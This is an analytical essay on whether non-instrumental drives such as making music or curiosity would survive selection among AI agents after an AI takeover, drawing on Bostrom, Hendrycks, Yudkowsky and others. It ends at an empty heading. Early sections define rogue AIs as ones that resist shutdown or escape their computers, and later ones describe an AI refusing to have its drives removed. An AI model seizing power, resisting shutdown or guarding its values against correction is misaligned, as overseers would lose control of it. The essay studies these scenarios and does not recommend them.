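# Whether art, play and curiosity would survive competition among AI agents after an AI takeover

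## The question: AI agents in control, with drives that cost something

Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) systems may one day take control of the world from humans. If that happened, would art, play and curiosity survive among the AIs? Suppose two equally capable AIs then held equal shares of the world's computers, factories and power stations. One uses a tenth of its computing power to compose music that nobody needs. No human pays for the music, no other AI gives anything in exchange for it, and composing does not make the AI better at anything else. The other AI puts everything it has into more computers, better defences and more copies of itself.

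At the start the difference is small, with the rival investing ten units for every nine that the composer invests, but it could add up. The rival may grow until the composer holds a negligible share of the world, or until the rival can take what the composer has. The composer may see this coming and give up music to keep pace. Or it may build successors (copies, upgraded versions, new designs that carry on its work) without the taste for music. In each case the world ends up with less music, even though no AI had anything against it. The process is called selection when the make-up of the population changes because one type of agent gains resources or copies faster than another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued, mainly about uploaded human minds, that selection could eliminate play and leisure.

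### Takeover, and where human-like drives might come from

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown or escaping from the computers it runs on. A takeover has happened when rogue AIs are the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. Carlsmith prefers the phrase "loss of control", because "takeover" suggests one coordinated coup. He also includes cases in which many AIs break free separately, for different reasons, and go on fighting and trading among themselves. He does not count cases in which humans hand over power voluntarily.

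The composer could face the same competition whether AI agents seized power or humans handed it over voluntarily, because in either case humans would no longer set the terms. At present, a company decides what character its model should have and customers pay for the computing, so a chatbot with an amusing manner can bring in enough money to cover its running costs. After a takeover, nobody would have to maintain this arrangement.

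It is less obvious why an AI would want to compose music. The best reason to expect it is how developers train current systems. Large language models, which power today's chatbots, first learn to predict human text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to do this by simulating the people and characters in the text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. The assistant would then have human traits that nobody trained for. One of their examples is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon and seemed to reason worse when it did, a behavior developers would be unlikely to reward. Their employer Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, goes further in its *persona selection model* announcement and says it would not know how to train an assistant that is not human-like,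 even if it tried. An AI might acquire a taste for music from human text in the same way.

Marks and colleagues also report something that looks like a stable preference. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a coin toss decides between a simple dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water, and let the model continue it. The model wrote that the coin landed on the side for the dice problem 88 per cent of the time and on the side for the poisoning plan 1 per cent. Before its later training, the same model split roughly evenly over many variants of the text. But Anthropic trains its models to be averse to poisoning people, so the result is weak evidence about drives that nobody trained into them.

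Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran a more direct experiment on six models from mid-2025, with three runs each. The models were told that they had no task and could do what they wanted, and they had a memory that lasted through ten cycles of activity. In seven of the eighteen runs, the model set itself a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 devised a variant of an algorithm based on the behaviour of ants, wrote a program for it that it could not run, and checked the program for bugs. In the other eleven runs, the models investigated their own workings or philosophised about their own nature. This looks a good deal like curiosity, but the instructions encouraged it by describing the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration". The models also gave nothing up by exploring, since they had no other use for the time. Szeider thinks the behaviour probably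 reflects training data and architecture rather than self-awareness.

There are also reasons to expect human-like drives to fade. Marks and colleagues do not know how much of a model's behaviour their account covers, and they think part of the case for it may weaken as developers scale up the later stages of training. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, expects future models to do much of their training on automated tasks with automated scoring. The drives he says such training could instil include making good use of resources and "avoiding doing anything that isn't strictly necessary for the task at hand", which would keep an AI from composing. Davidson adds that if an AI has seized power, its training failed in at least some respect, so the pleasant manners of present chatbots may be a poor guide to it. It is therefore uncertain whether AIs like the composer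 will ever exist, and what competition would do to them if they did is a separate problem.

### A test for drives of this kind

A non-instrumental drive is a disposition to do or want something for its own sake. It is hard to distinguish from a drive that serves some further purpose, because both usually produce the same behaviour. A drive is non-instrumental if the agent would still act on it after gaining a more efficient way to achieve each of its other goals. This test concerns what the agent does and wants, and leaves open whether it feels anything.

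Curiosity shows why a test is necessary. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares complains that people conflate three things: curiosity as something we value for its own sake, as a drive that evolution gave us, and as a set of behaviours that help in figuring out the world. An AI that gets anything difficult done will need the behaviours, but it may not care about inquiry for its own sake. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a more efficient way to produce the behaviours than a drive. A mind can estimate how much a discovery is likely to help with its other goals, and investigate when the estimate justifies the effort. It can also allow for surprises. If discoloured ground occasionally hides treasure, the mind can check such patches when that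 takes little effort, without enjoying it.

An AI might study engines because it wants faster spacecraft. If it would stop once it was given a finished design better than any it could have found, its curiosity is instrumental. An AI that keeps taking engines apart when it knows there are no useful improvements left to find has a non-instrumental drive. Most real cases would presumably be mixtures. If an AI studies engines twice as much as the value of the information warrants, it does half of that studying for its own sake.

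Curiosity about dead languages looks non-instrumental, since knowing Etruscan doesn't help anyone build a better spacecraft. But an AI might be reading Etruscan inscriptions to practise code-breaking. To check, one would have to offer it a better course in code-breaking and see whether it still went back to the inscriptions. Two different wants could pass this test. An AI that only wants to know how the language worked would be satisfied with a complete grammar, which would take almost no resources to provide. If it wants to do the deciphering itself, the grammar is no use to it, and satisfying it would take far more resources.

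Rest that restores performance fails the test. Suppose an AI periodically stops work to reorganise its memory, and works better afterwards. Once it can reorganise its memory on a spare machine without stopping, it has no reason to keep the habit. This option is hypothetical in the test, but AIs would often have it in practice. A commenter on Soares's post points out that a kitten must play at hunting because nobody can copy a grown cat's brain into its skull, whereas an AI's skills can be copied in full. The commenter adds that some of what dreaming may do for animals could run in parallel on a server farm.

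The essay on If Anyone Builds It suggests that even an AI which starts out with a basic curiosity drive might choose to replace it with a more efficient calculation. That seems right for an AI that regards its curiosity as a tool, but wrong for one that values inquiry in itself. The same essay argues that an AI that wants only titanium cubes would refuse to turn itself into a seeker of happiness, because there would then be fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, the composer would refuse to have its drive to make music removed. So, apart from accidents, the threat to its music comes from its rivals.

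### What makes a drive costly

A drive is costly when it uses resources that could otherwise have increased the agent's growth, security or number of copies. A drive to compose music is not costly if it only uses processors that would otherwise be idle. Curiosity is costly if an AI becomes so absorbed in a puzzle that it responds late to an attack on its power stations, even if the puzzle takes very little computing.

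How often the agent spends matters as well as how much. Suppose the composer spends a tenth of its wealth on one enormous organ and never spends anything on music again. If both AIs grow at the same rate from then on, the composer stays at nine-tenths of its rival's size indefinitely, unless size itself brings an advantage. Spending a tenth of its computing power on music every year, as in the original case, does more damage, because the composer has less to reinvest each year and the gap widens for as long as growth depends on reinvestment.

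The agent can also delay acting on some drives. If the composer cares only that the music exists at some point, it can invest as much as its rival now and compose once the competition is over, if it ever is. An AI that would count a century without music as a loss does not have this option. So the same tenth of computing power may be a serious handicap or none, depending on exactly what the AI wants from music.

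### One ruler, a pact, or neither

How much these drives disadvantage an AI depends on what competitors it has. In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge sorted AI futures into "monotheism", where one AI outstrips the rest and gets all the power, and "polytheism", where many AIs, perhaps trillions, compete economically or militarily. In an intermediate case, several AIs share power and bind themselves by an agreement.

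If one AI is in control, it can spend resources on music and grow more slowly without a rival taking advantage. AIs bound by an agreement can do the same, as long as the agreement holds and stops any member from cutting back on music and using the saved resources to overrun the others. (Bostrom's term "singleton" covers both a lone AI and a stable alliance, because it means any world order with one decision-making power at the top.) The question matters mainly when there are many AIs and no common authority. A rival can then put the resources it doesn't spend on music into factories, and nothing prevents it from making weapons in them. Each AI that cuts back makes it more dangerous for its neighbours not to.

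Millidge thinks a world of many AIs is quite likely, because one AI could pull far ahead of the others only if gains in intelligence did not get harder to make, and most returns in the real world diminish. The messy takeover Carlsmith describes, in which rogue AIs still fight and trade among themselves, would also lead to a world of many AIs. Millidge doubts that competition would strip such a world of all values, partly because he sees play and curiosity as useful ways of exploring.

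A lone ruler or an alliance can contain the same competition on a smaller scale. A single AI may run as millions of copies. If it allots processors to whichever copies report the most work done, the copies that compose music will get fewer processors, and the next year there will be fewer of those copies. AIs that have agreed not to make war may still compete for trade, or for influence over the agreement itself. A single authority does not settle whether art survives if the parts beneath it still gain or lose by how much effort they put into music.

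### Why the answer matters

The answer affects how bad a takeover by misaligned AIs (AIs whose aims differ from those their makers intended) would be. Davidson expects that AIs that seized power would pursue goals humans could recognise and broadly approve of. In what he calls a rough research note, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a takeover by a human. But his estimate is about the values the AIs start with. If competition then removes any drives that use up resources, those values are a poor guide to the world that eventually results. Otherwise, a future without human control might still contain music, or mathematics done for the love of it, even if no humans were left to share in either.

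People who accept the argument in *If Anyone Builds It* will find this question less pressing. They think AIs are very unlikely to have drives resembling human ones, so competition would have few such drives to destroy. The question matters most to people who think some AIs would have these drives and others would not.

Selection also doesn't favour the drives that humans like. The same essay describes an AI with 200 separate wants, none of them humanlike, including one for a peculiar sort of symmetry and one for code that uses memory elegantly. If that AI used a tenth of its computing power on symmetry, it would fall behind just as the composer does, though humans would have much less reason to mind.

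## The argument that work drives out play

The fullest argument that competition could eliminate play concerns humans who have become software. Bostrom makes it in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), against what he calls the Panglossian view that evolution will probably keep leading somewhere good because it has so far produced minds, language and rising living standards. He thinks this record is weak evidence. If life had died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, observers on the rest would still see a long run of success in their past. And even if intelligent life was nearly certain to arise, the next stage of evolution may not suit the minds that exist now.

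Bostrom claims only that nobody can rule out the outcomes he describes, and he sees no strong reason for or against treating them as the default. His scenarios are vivid enough that readers can easily forget how limited his claim is, and some later writers have claimed much more.

### Outsourced minds and minds that only work

Both scenarios involve uploading, a hypothetical technology for scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as a program. An upload can copy itself. In the "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario, modules of an uploaded mind, such as its ability to do arithmetic, can also be separated and connected to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so uploads face pressure to standardise. An upload can then rent arithmetic from a specialist firm instead of keeping its own, and do the same with language and even with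 the module that decides how to run its life. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they are less efficient than uploads that buy these services, so they lose out over time.

The result is a very productive economy of modules and large assemblies of modules, possibly with no conscious being in it. Bostrom compares the assemblies to corporations and states, which are complex and powerful but, most people assume, feel nothing. He objects to this outcome because nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth, not because machines would have replaced biological humans. The outcome would be different if the most efficient unit were about as complex as a human mind, perhaps because an arithmetic module works well only with the language module it developed alongside. Bostrom accepts that this could happen. But human minds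 evolved under the limits of neurons, which can't copy a skill or send large amounts of data to another brain, and he sees no reason to be confident that the same design would win without those limits.

In "All-Work-And-No-Fun" the workers may stay conscious, but they stop doing things for their own sake. Bostrom lists humour, games, art, dancing, philosophy, scientific discovery and friendship among the things that could disappear. People enjoy these things because the dispositions behind them helped their ancestors to reproduce, but those dispositions may not help in future. The fittest worker might be one that works without a break to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". This scenario is closer to the case of the AI that composes music, because the music can disappear whether or not anyone is conscious.

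The economist Robin Hanson describes such a society in detail in *The Age of Em*. His uploads reproduce by exact copying, often in whole teams, and work most of the time because their wages barely cover subsistence. Hanson finds this less dismal than it sounds. In the online discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's notes on a later book by Bostrom, he points out that uploads need never be hungry or ill and could live in what we would consider luxury. Another participant replied that if the luxury distracted them at all, uploads indifferent to it would displace them.

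The uploads might also enjoy the work. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from that later book, Bostrom (2014) notes that whoever owns the uploads could directly adjust their moods to make them as productive as possible. He says we don't know whether the most productive mood would be joyful eagerness or a sullen, anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. If it is eagerness, some non-instrumental drives would survive, such as a love of building power stations for its own sake. Acting on that drive takes no resources away from the agent's other goals as long as it needs power stations anyway. Composing is at risk because it usually does take resources away from them.

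### Why the present is a poor guide

Humans still make art, including orchestral music, even though they compete with one another. Bostrom explains this by arguing that humanity is in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our dispositions evolved under earlier conditions and do not maximise reproduction under present ones. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but very few men do. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. If technology and society somehow stopped changing, Bostrom would expect people to evolve a direct desire for offspring or a strong aversion to contraception. Culture might produce such attitudes sooner than evolution would. Among the Hutterites, a Protestant sect that rejects birth control, the average woman has nine children.

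Slow reproduction also protects living standards, because average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. A human couple can have about one child a year, and each child takes about fifteen years to mature. An upload or an AI could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would be an adult from the start. Bostrom thinks such a population could double in days. At one doubling a week, a single upload would have more than a billion copies after thirty weeks, given enough computers to run them. No economy could keep up with that for long. Even if a civilisation spread into space at the speed of light, its resources would grow only polynomially, while unlimited copying is exponential. Income per copy would fall until each could barely pay its running costs, much as the economist Thomas Malthus expected of human workers. From then on, an upload that spent money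 on music would be less likely to survive.

Disequilibrium doesn't fully explain play because, as Bostrom admits, people already danced and joked in the Pleistocene, long before contraception or high incomes. Such behaviour may have been adaptive then, for instance because it advertised health or wealth, though he doubts that software would need to advertise in this way.

The essay *Technology will destroy human nature* describes an experiment in which selection removed nearly everything except the ability to be copied. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials for copying it, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and kept repeating this. The fastest copiers won each round, and after 74 generations a strand of 4,500 bases had shrunk to 220. The essay predicts something similar for minds once technology loosens the constraints that made human traits useful.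 The experiment shows how far selection can go, but Spiegelman made the conditions ideal for it. He supplied everything the discarded genes had once helped to obtain, and the slower strands couldn't defend themselves or make a pact.

### The argument in five premises

Bostrom's argument has five premises, though he doesn't set them out as a numbered list. If all five are true, agents that spend resources on music end up with a negligible share of the world.

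1. Agents differ in how much they spend on non-instrumental drives. If every agent spent the same proportion, selection would have nothing to work on, whether the proportion was a tenth or zero. Bostrom thinks a population as uniform as this is out of reach. Some people alive today would happily give up leisure and copy themselves in bulk, and a few of them would be enough, since they would multiply. New variants could also appear when agents combined modules, added abilities or simply learned. Preventing that might take a ban on all personal experiment, and he considers such a fossilised world undesirable in itself.

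2. Successors inherit the difference. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives a case in which this premise appears to fail. Supporters of Quiverfull, a Christian movement that favours huge families, calculated that with eight children per couple against everyone else's two, they could grow from 2 per cent of the population to half of it in three generations. But they also reported that 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, a couple with eight children raises 1.6 new members, fewer than the two it takes to replace the parents. Software can check its copies for errors, so losses on this scale seem unlikely unless successors learn or redesign themselves a great deal. To rescue the music, the losses would also have to run the right way, with the offspring of hard-working AIs taking up composing at least as often as the offspring of composers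 gave it up.

3. Spending on these drives slows growth. It doesn't if the music uses only idle processors or can wait, or if the agent already has everything it could usefully invest in.

4. Competition lasts long enough for the differences to add up. How long that is depends on the size of the cost. A single ruler, a binding pact or defences that no rival could break might end the contest early. Fast technological change may also interrupt it, because a way of life that pays under one technology has no time to take over before the next one arrives. Guive Assadi, a researcher who has developed Bostrom's idea, suggests this as one reason why the modern world contains so many practices that look wasteful. He adds that selection could catch up if technology ever stopped changing.

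5. Nothing offsets the disadvantage. This is false if the drive earns back what it costs, as curiosity might by turning up inventions that no calculation would have led to. It is also false if somebody subsidises the agents that have the drive. Bostrom's own remedy is of this kind, and he thinks only a world authority could make it work.

Some of these premises are much safer than others. It would be surprising if many AIs all had exactly the same tastes, and software should inherit its maker's traits more reliably than children inherit their parents'. The doubtful premises are that spending must slow growth, that the competition continues, and that nothing offsets the loss. Each can also be partly true. If the composer's music earned back half the resources spent on it, the composer would still lose ground, but more slowly.

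### Dying out, shrinking and giving up early

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which rivals could outcompete eudaemonic agents, his term for agents that keep both consciousness and interests pursued for their own sake. In the usual sense, the rivals gradually acquire the eudaemonic agents' resources, and the eudaemonic agents die out. In the second sense, the eudaemonic agents live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their share of the world's population and wealth keeps falling. If the composer and its rival start with equal wealth, and the composer's doubles every year while the rival's triples, then after ten years the composer is about a thousand times richer than when it started but holds less than 2 per cent of their combined wealth.

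Bostrom doubts that agents in this position could hold off their rivals forever. Even if they could, he would call their shrinking share of resources a disaster because of the lost opportunity. Property rights might protect what the composer already owned, while unclaimed matter and energy went to whoever expanded fastest, and none of that would go into music. The smaller percentage alone doesn't trouble him. He says elsewhere in the essay that agents with no interests of their own could be welcome if they added to the total resources available, even if they reduced the eudaemonic agents' share. He judges an outcome by how much of the world's wealth could have supported worthwhile lives but didn't. Someone who asks only whether music would survive might be satisfied with the same outcome.

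Music could also disappear long before either kind of defeat. Bostrom observes that rival powers may cut back on such activities before anyone overruns them, if they expect to lose by continuing. The change could then come almost at once, whereas selection would take a long time to produce it. He is writing about powers that each govern a whole population, but the reasoning also applies to a single AI. The composer may stop composing today if it can calculate that its rival will be strong enough to attack in fifty years.

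This can happen even if successors inherit nothing and the competition is short. The composer only has to see the danger and believe that economising would help. Selection in the strict sense hasn't begun, because no type of agent has displaced another. The composer still has its taste for music and can start again if the danger passes, which would be impossible if it had been replaced by an agent that never cared for music. Bostrom notes, though, that agents might have to suppress such inclinations for ever to stay competitive. Foresight also doesn't always favour work, since an AI that expects to lose whatever it does has good reason to compose while it can.

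### Traps that nobody chose

Alexander took up the idea in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", which uses the name of an ancient god for the forces that push competitors into giving up what they value. In one example, rats arrive on an empty island and have time to make art. Their numbers grow until there is barely enough food. One sect then gives up art to spend more time foraging, and fewer of its members die. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out within a few generations. Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races and in industries where a decent employer can't raise wages without going bankrupt. In each case, one competitor gains by sacrificing something valuable, the others have to follow, and they all end up about as competitive as before but without what they gave up.

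Alexander's main addition is to explain why this hasn't already gone further. He names four restraints. Resources are sometimes plentiful, as when a dead whale sinks to the sea floor and the first animals to find it can eat all they like. Bodies have physical limits, so an employer who never lets workers sleep gets less work out of them. Firms have to please customers to win, and politicians have to please voters. And people can coordinate, through governments or less formal rules. Alexander argues that technology could undermine the first three restraints, because rapid copying uses up any surplus, machines don't need sleep, and once robots do the work, nobody has to keep human workers or customers happy. He argues that coordination would probably not be strong enough to make up for this.

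Alexander made a stronger claim in a blog post from the same month, Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014). He is "pretty sure" that harsh competition, combined with an ability to edit minds, necessarily removes everything that isn't as productive as possible, including art and hobbies. Editing makes the process faster, because an agent can drop a taste without waiting for its descendants to lose it. But "necessarily" is a much stronger claim than Bostrom makes, and Alexander asserts much of his picture of such an economy without defending it at length. He also says he thinks a world under a single power is more likely. One reply, Nintil's *slaying alexanders moloch*, argues that he is too pessimistic because he seems to assume completely selfish agents, and that making them even slightly less selfish, at 95 per cent, would change the conclusion. That might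 help agents who can reward each other's restraint, but it would do less for the rats, whose island has no food to spare.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone slightly dissatisfied and competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as an election. His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land, but early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Over thousands of years farming spread almost everywhere, although Assadi thinks most people would probably have rejected it if given the choice.

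He describes two ways competition could determine the long-term future. If technology eventually stops advancing, whatever practices are most advantageous at that point may persist indefinitely. Or competition may change what the competitors want, so that even if they later gain control of events, they choose based on those changed wants. For example, AIs that had lost their taste for music over a century of competition would have no reason to bring it back once the competition ended.

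Assadi also shows how to set a minimum for the probability of an evolutionary future. He thinks it is hard to see what could prevent one other than a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defence. If nothing else could, the probability is at least the chance that all three are missing. He gives no figures, but if each had a 50% chance of being missing, given that those listed before it were missing, the minimum would be one in eight. Like Bostrom, he concludes that it would be a mistake to dismiss the possibility of such a future.

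His definition leaves open whether such a future would be good or bad. Hanson, whom *Superintelligence 18* quotes at length, advises people to study how their strange descendants would live before disowning them, because foragers despised the farmers' way of life and farmers despised the industrial one. This is a fair point about uploads who work long hours and take pride in it, but it is weaker if the descendants have no point of view to study, as in the outsourcing scenario.

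### When the agents are AIs

Bostrom's 2004 essay is about uploads and mentions AIs largely in passing. Assadi discusses digital minds that might lose traits they no longer need, as whales lost their feet, but he treats an AI takeover as an alternative to an evolutionary future. He suggests lowering the estimated probability of an evolutionary future by the chance that humanity dies out or uncontrolled AIs seize power first. Still, his definition of such a future depends on what the dominant actors would have chosen, and after a takeover those actors would be AIs. The definition would fit if nearly all of them valued music and competition eliminated it anyway, but if half had wanted only growth from the start, many of them would have chosen that outcome.

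AIs may start with fewer enjoyments to lose than uploaded humans, who would have the full human set. An AI has only the drives that its training happened to give it, so more of the original population might spend nothing on play. That would make the premise that agents differ more likely to hold.

The drives might also be easier to remove from an AI than from a person. In a human brain, play, rest and invention may be so closely connected that nobody could remove one without damaging the others. Bostrom suggests that an AI without this animal inheritance might run on an explicit statement of its goals, with nothing that corresponds to pleasure or pain. Today's language models are a less clear case, because they learned their skills and any tastes they have from the same human text. If skills and tastes are hard to separate, a successor without a taste for music might also be worse at engineering.

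In Bostrom's upload economy, investors decide how their workers feel. After a takeover, the composer would have no owner to overrule its refusal to have its taste for music removed. According to Assadi, AIs could keep their values unusually well because they need not die, can correct errors in their stored data, and can restore an earlier version of themselves if their goals drift. He suggests that this stability could help a civilisation choose its future. Among independent rivals, however, it would preserve a rival's indifference to music just as well as the composer's love of it, and selection is most effective when differences last.

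A program can copy itself in moments, but each copy needs a computer and electricity. Once the AIs had filled all the machines that humans left behind, they could multiply only as fast as they built more machines or made better use of the ones they had. Until then, they might have something like the whale carcass in Alexander's essay, a surplus large enough that they would lose little by making music. Since copies are quick to make, that period could be short.

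The competitors may also be groups of copies instead of single minds. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that selection among uploads would favour groups whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the whole. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) applied the reasoning to intelligent software in general and compared such groups to social insects. A group like this might keep a few copies composing while the rest worked, and its disadvantage against rivals would depend on how much of the whole group's resources the composing used. Copies willing to die for the group would presumably also stop composing if it needed their processors.

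The outsourcing scenario changes most, because it is about the loss of consciousness, and AIs may never have been conscious. An unconscious AI could still compose music for its own sake. Bostrom wouldn't call it a eudaemonic agent, and he might not regret its loss. But composing would take as much computing power as it would for a conscious AI, and put it at the same competitive disadvantage.

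## How large a cost selection needs, and how long it takes

Devoting a tenth of its computing power to music could be harmless or fatal to an AI agent, and so could devoting even a hundredth. The outcome depends on how far the agent's rival grows and whether the two ever stop competing.

### What selection needs

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble the earlier ones they come from, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AIs will probably meet all three. They don't need genes or ordinary reproduction to do so. A new AI can resemble an old one because somebody modified the old one to make it, because it imitates the old one, or because both were developed from the same data and training methods.

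Hendrycks also gives a stricter version, from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which the trait itself must cause part of the difference in growth. Suppose composers grow more slowly only because they happened to start with older power stations. Music would become less common for a while, but the decline would stop once everyone had rebuilt their stations.

These conditions settle whether selection happens at all. The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, gives its speed. Its simplest form is:

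ΔZ = Cov(w, z)

Here z is an agent's trait, the share of its income that it spends on music. Z is the average of z across all agents, weighted by their resources, and ΔZ is the change in that average over one period. An agent's relative fitness, w, is the factor by which its resources grew during the period, divided by the average factor for all agents. Cov is covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. One calculates it by multiplying each agent's distance from the average w by its distance from the average z, then averaging the results. The covariance is negative if agents that spend more of their income on music grow more slowly.

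Suppose the composer and its rival start with equal resources. The composer spends 10 per cent of its resources on music and the rival spends nothing, so Z, the average share, is 5 per cent. The rival then doubles its resources, while the composer grows nine-tenths as fast and multiplies its resources by 1.9. Dividing each factor by the average, 1.95, gives a w of about 1.026 for the rival and 0.974 for the composer. The covariance is about −0.0013, so one doubling lowers the average share spent on music only slightly, from 5 per cent to 4.87 per cent.

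The simple form of the equation assumes that successors spend the same share as their predecessors. If the composer's successors spent a larger share, the equation would need a second term for changes within each line of descent.

### Why exact copies leave little to select

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the equation to dispute the claim that limited resources and competing replicators are enough to guarantee selection pressure, and asks how much pressure there would be. Companies compete, go bankrupt and sometimes spin off smaller companies, but a spin-off resembles its parent so loosely that the effects of selection fade after a few generations. A gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, and it can do so only because DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases.

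Self-copying nanodevices, hypothetical machines that would build copies of themselves from atoms, have the opposite problem. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, proposed encrypting their building instructions so that one altered bit would scramble the whole text. Every working device would then carry identical instructions. If z is the same for all of them, the covariance is zero, however much they compete. Yudkowsky accepts that a faulty robot arm might pass its fault on to the next device even if the instructions stay the same, but he thinks such faults would hardly affect the rate of copying. In his example, a lucky fault cuts copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999.

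AIs are more like the nanodevices than the companies, because software can check its copies for errors. If every AI in the world ran the same model, with the same taste for music, none would outcompete the others. If they all came from five models, selection could act on only five types, even with billions of copies of each. It could change their proportions, but it would stop once one type had taken over.

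Two types of AI would be enough to threaten music, though. A commenter on the essay pointed out that Yudkowsky's conditions apply to building complex adaptations over many steps, whereas a single step can have dramatic results. A nanodevice that lost the part that makes it stop copying could overrun everything without evolving further. Music could disappear in the same way if some AIs never cared for it.

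Copies of a single model might not stay alike either. They would do different work, store different memories and perhaps receive further training. A copy that found music distracting during a war might leave its successors a note advising them against it, and the difference would last as long as they inherited the note. Hendrycks thinks agents would have a reason to avoid making perfect clones, because a rival that found a weakness in one would have found it in all of them. That seems right, but an AI could vary its security software without changing its taste for music. Defending itself this way would make its copies' tastes vary only if those tastes were hard to separate from their skills.

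### While there is room to grow

Suppose two types of AI are expanding into resources that nobody owns. The rival's resources grow at a rate g per year. The composer's grow at (1 − c)g, where c is the fraction of its growth that the music costs. After t years the rival has multiplied its resources by a factor G, which equals e^(gt), where e is the constant 2.718 that describes continuous growth. The composer has multiplied its own by e^((1 − c)gt), which is G^(1 − c). If they started out equal, the composer's resources divided by the rival's are now:

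G^(1 − c) / G = G^(−c)

The table gives this ratio for some illustrative values. Nobody knows what music would cost an AI or how far AIs would grow.

| Growth lost to music (c) | Rival grows 10⁶-fold | Rival grows 10²⁰-fold | Rival grows 10⁴⁰-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |

Increasing humanity's present energy use by a factor of 10²⁰ would take the output of about five million suns. If a rival grew that much, a composer that started with equal resources but gave up a tenth of its growth rate would end up with a hundredth of the rival's resources, which is still far more than it started with. A composer that gave up only a hundredth of its growth rate would hold nearly 39 per cent of their combined wealth. For that second composer to fall to a hundredth of its rival's size, the rival would have to grow by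 a factor of 10²⁰⁰, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Differences in growth alone therefore can't eliminate a drive that slows growth so little.

The speed of growth doesn't affect the final ratio between the composer and the rival. If the rival doubled every week, it would reach 10²⁰ in about fifteen months, and if it doubled every twenty years, it would take about 1,300 years.

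What the music displaces matters, because c is a fraction of growth, not of income. An AI that needs 80 per cent of its income for electricity, repairs and defence has 20 per cent left to invest. If it spends 10 per cent of its income on music, it loses half its growth, so c is 50 per cent. In Bostrom's overcrowded upload economy, where workers can barely pay their running costs, even a small indulgence could use up everything an agent might have invested. The same habit therefore takes a larger share of growth as competition reduces the surplus.

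The outcome also depends on how much the composers hold at the start. Suppose they have a million times the resources of the AIs that never compose, and composing lowers their growth rate by a tenth. When the non-composers have grown by a factor of 10²⁰, the composers still have ten thousand times as much. So if nearly every AI started with a taste for composing, most of the music could survive a long expansion.

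### When the world is full

Once every resource has an owner, one type of agent can gain only what another loses. Suppose agents keep losing their machines through war, bankruptcy or scrapping, and composers place 99 successors on the vacated machines for every 100 placed by an equal number of rivals. After n generations, the ratio of composers to rivals is 0.99ⁿ times its starting value. That factor is about 0.37 after 100 generations and 0.00004 after 1,000. If composers started with a million-to-one majority, the two types would be equal in number after roughly 1,400 generations.

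A handicap of 1 per cent does much more damage in a full world because turnover can go on for as long as the world does, whereas growth by a factor of 10²⁰ takes only 66 doublings. Even a handicap of a thousandth of one per cent would have the same effect after a million generations.

Chance gives composers some protection. Yudkowsky notes that a new gene's probability of taking over a population is only about twice its advantage, or 6 per cent for an advantage of 3 per cent, because most new genes disappear by bad luck while they are still rare. By the same formula, a single new AI with a 1 per cent advantage would have about a 2 per cent chance of founding a line that took over. The protection is weaker if such AIs keep appearing, or if they can hold reserves against bad luck.

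How long selection takes depends on what counts as a generation. Hendrycks expects AI generations to be very short, with several passing in minutes and perhaps billions in a human lifetime. But if an AI that composes music replaces itself with an upgraded version every hour, and each new version keeps both the machines and the taste for music, composers lose nothing. For selection to work against them, their machines have to pass to other AIs. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about nanodevices that have consumed the whole Earth, which would be so durable that the Sun might die before even one generation of them had been replaced. Among AIs, if 1 per cent of all computing power changed hands each year, a generation would last about a century and 1,000 generations about 100,000 years. If all of it went to the highest bidder every day, 1,000 generations would take less than three years.

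Whether the competition ends matters more than how many resources an agent uses for music. If competition ends when the unclaimed resources run out, drives that use few resources survive almost undiminished, and drives that use many keep a small share. If resources go on changing hands indefinitely, a drive that steadily uses more than it brings in will dwindle to almost nothing, however small the loss.

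### The cost of eyes in the dark

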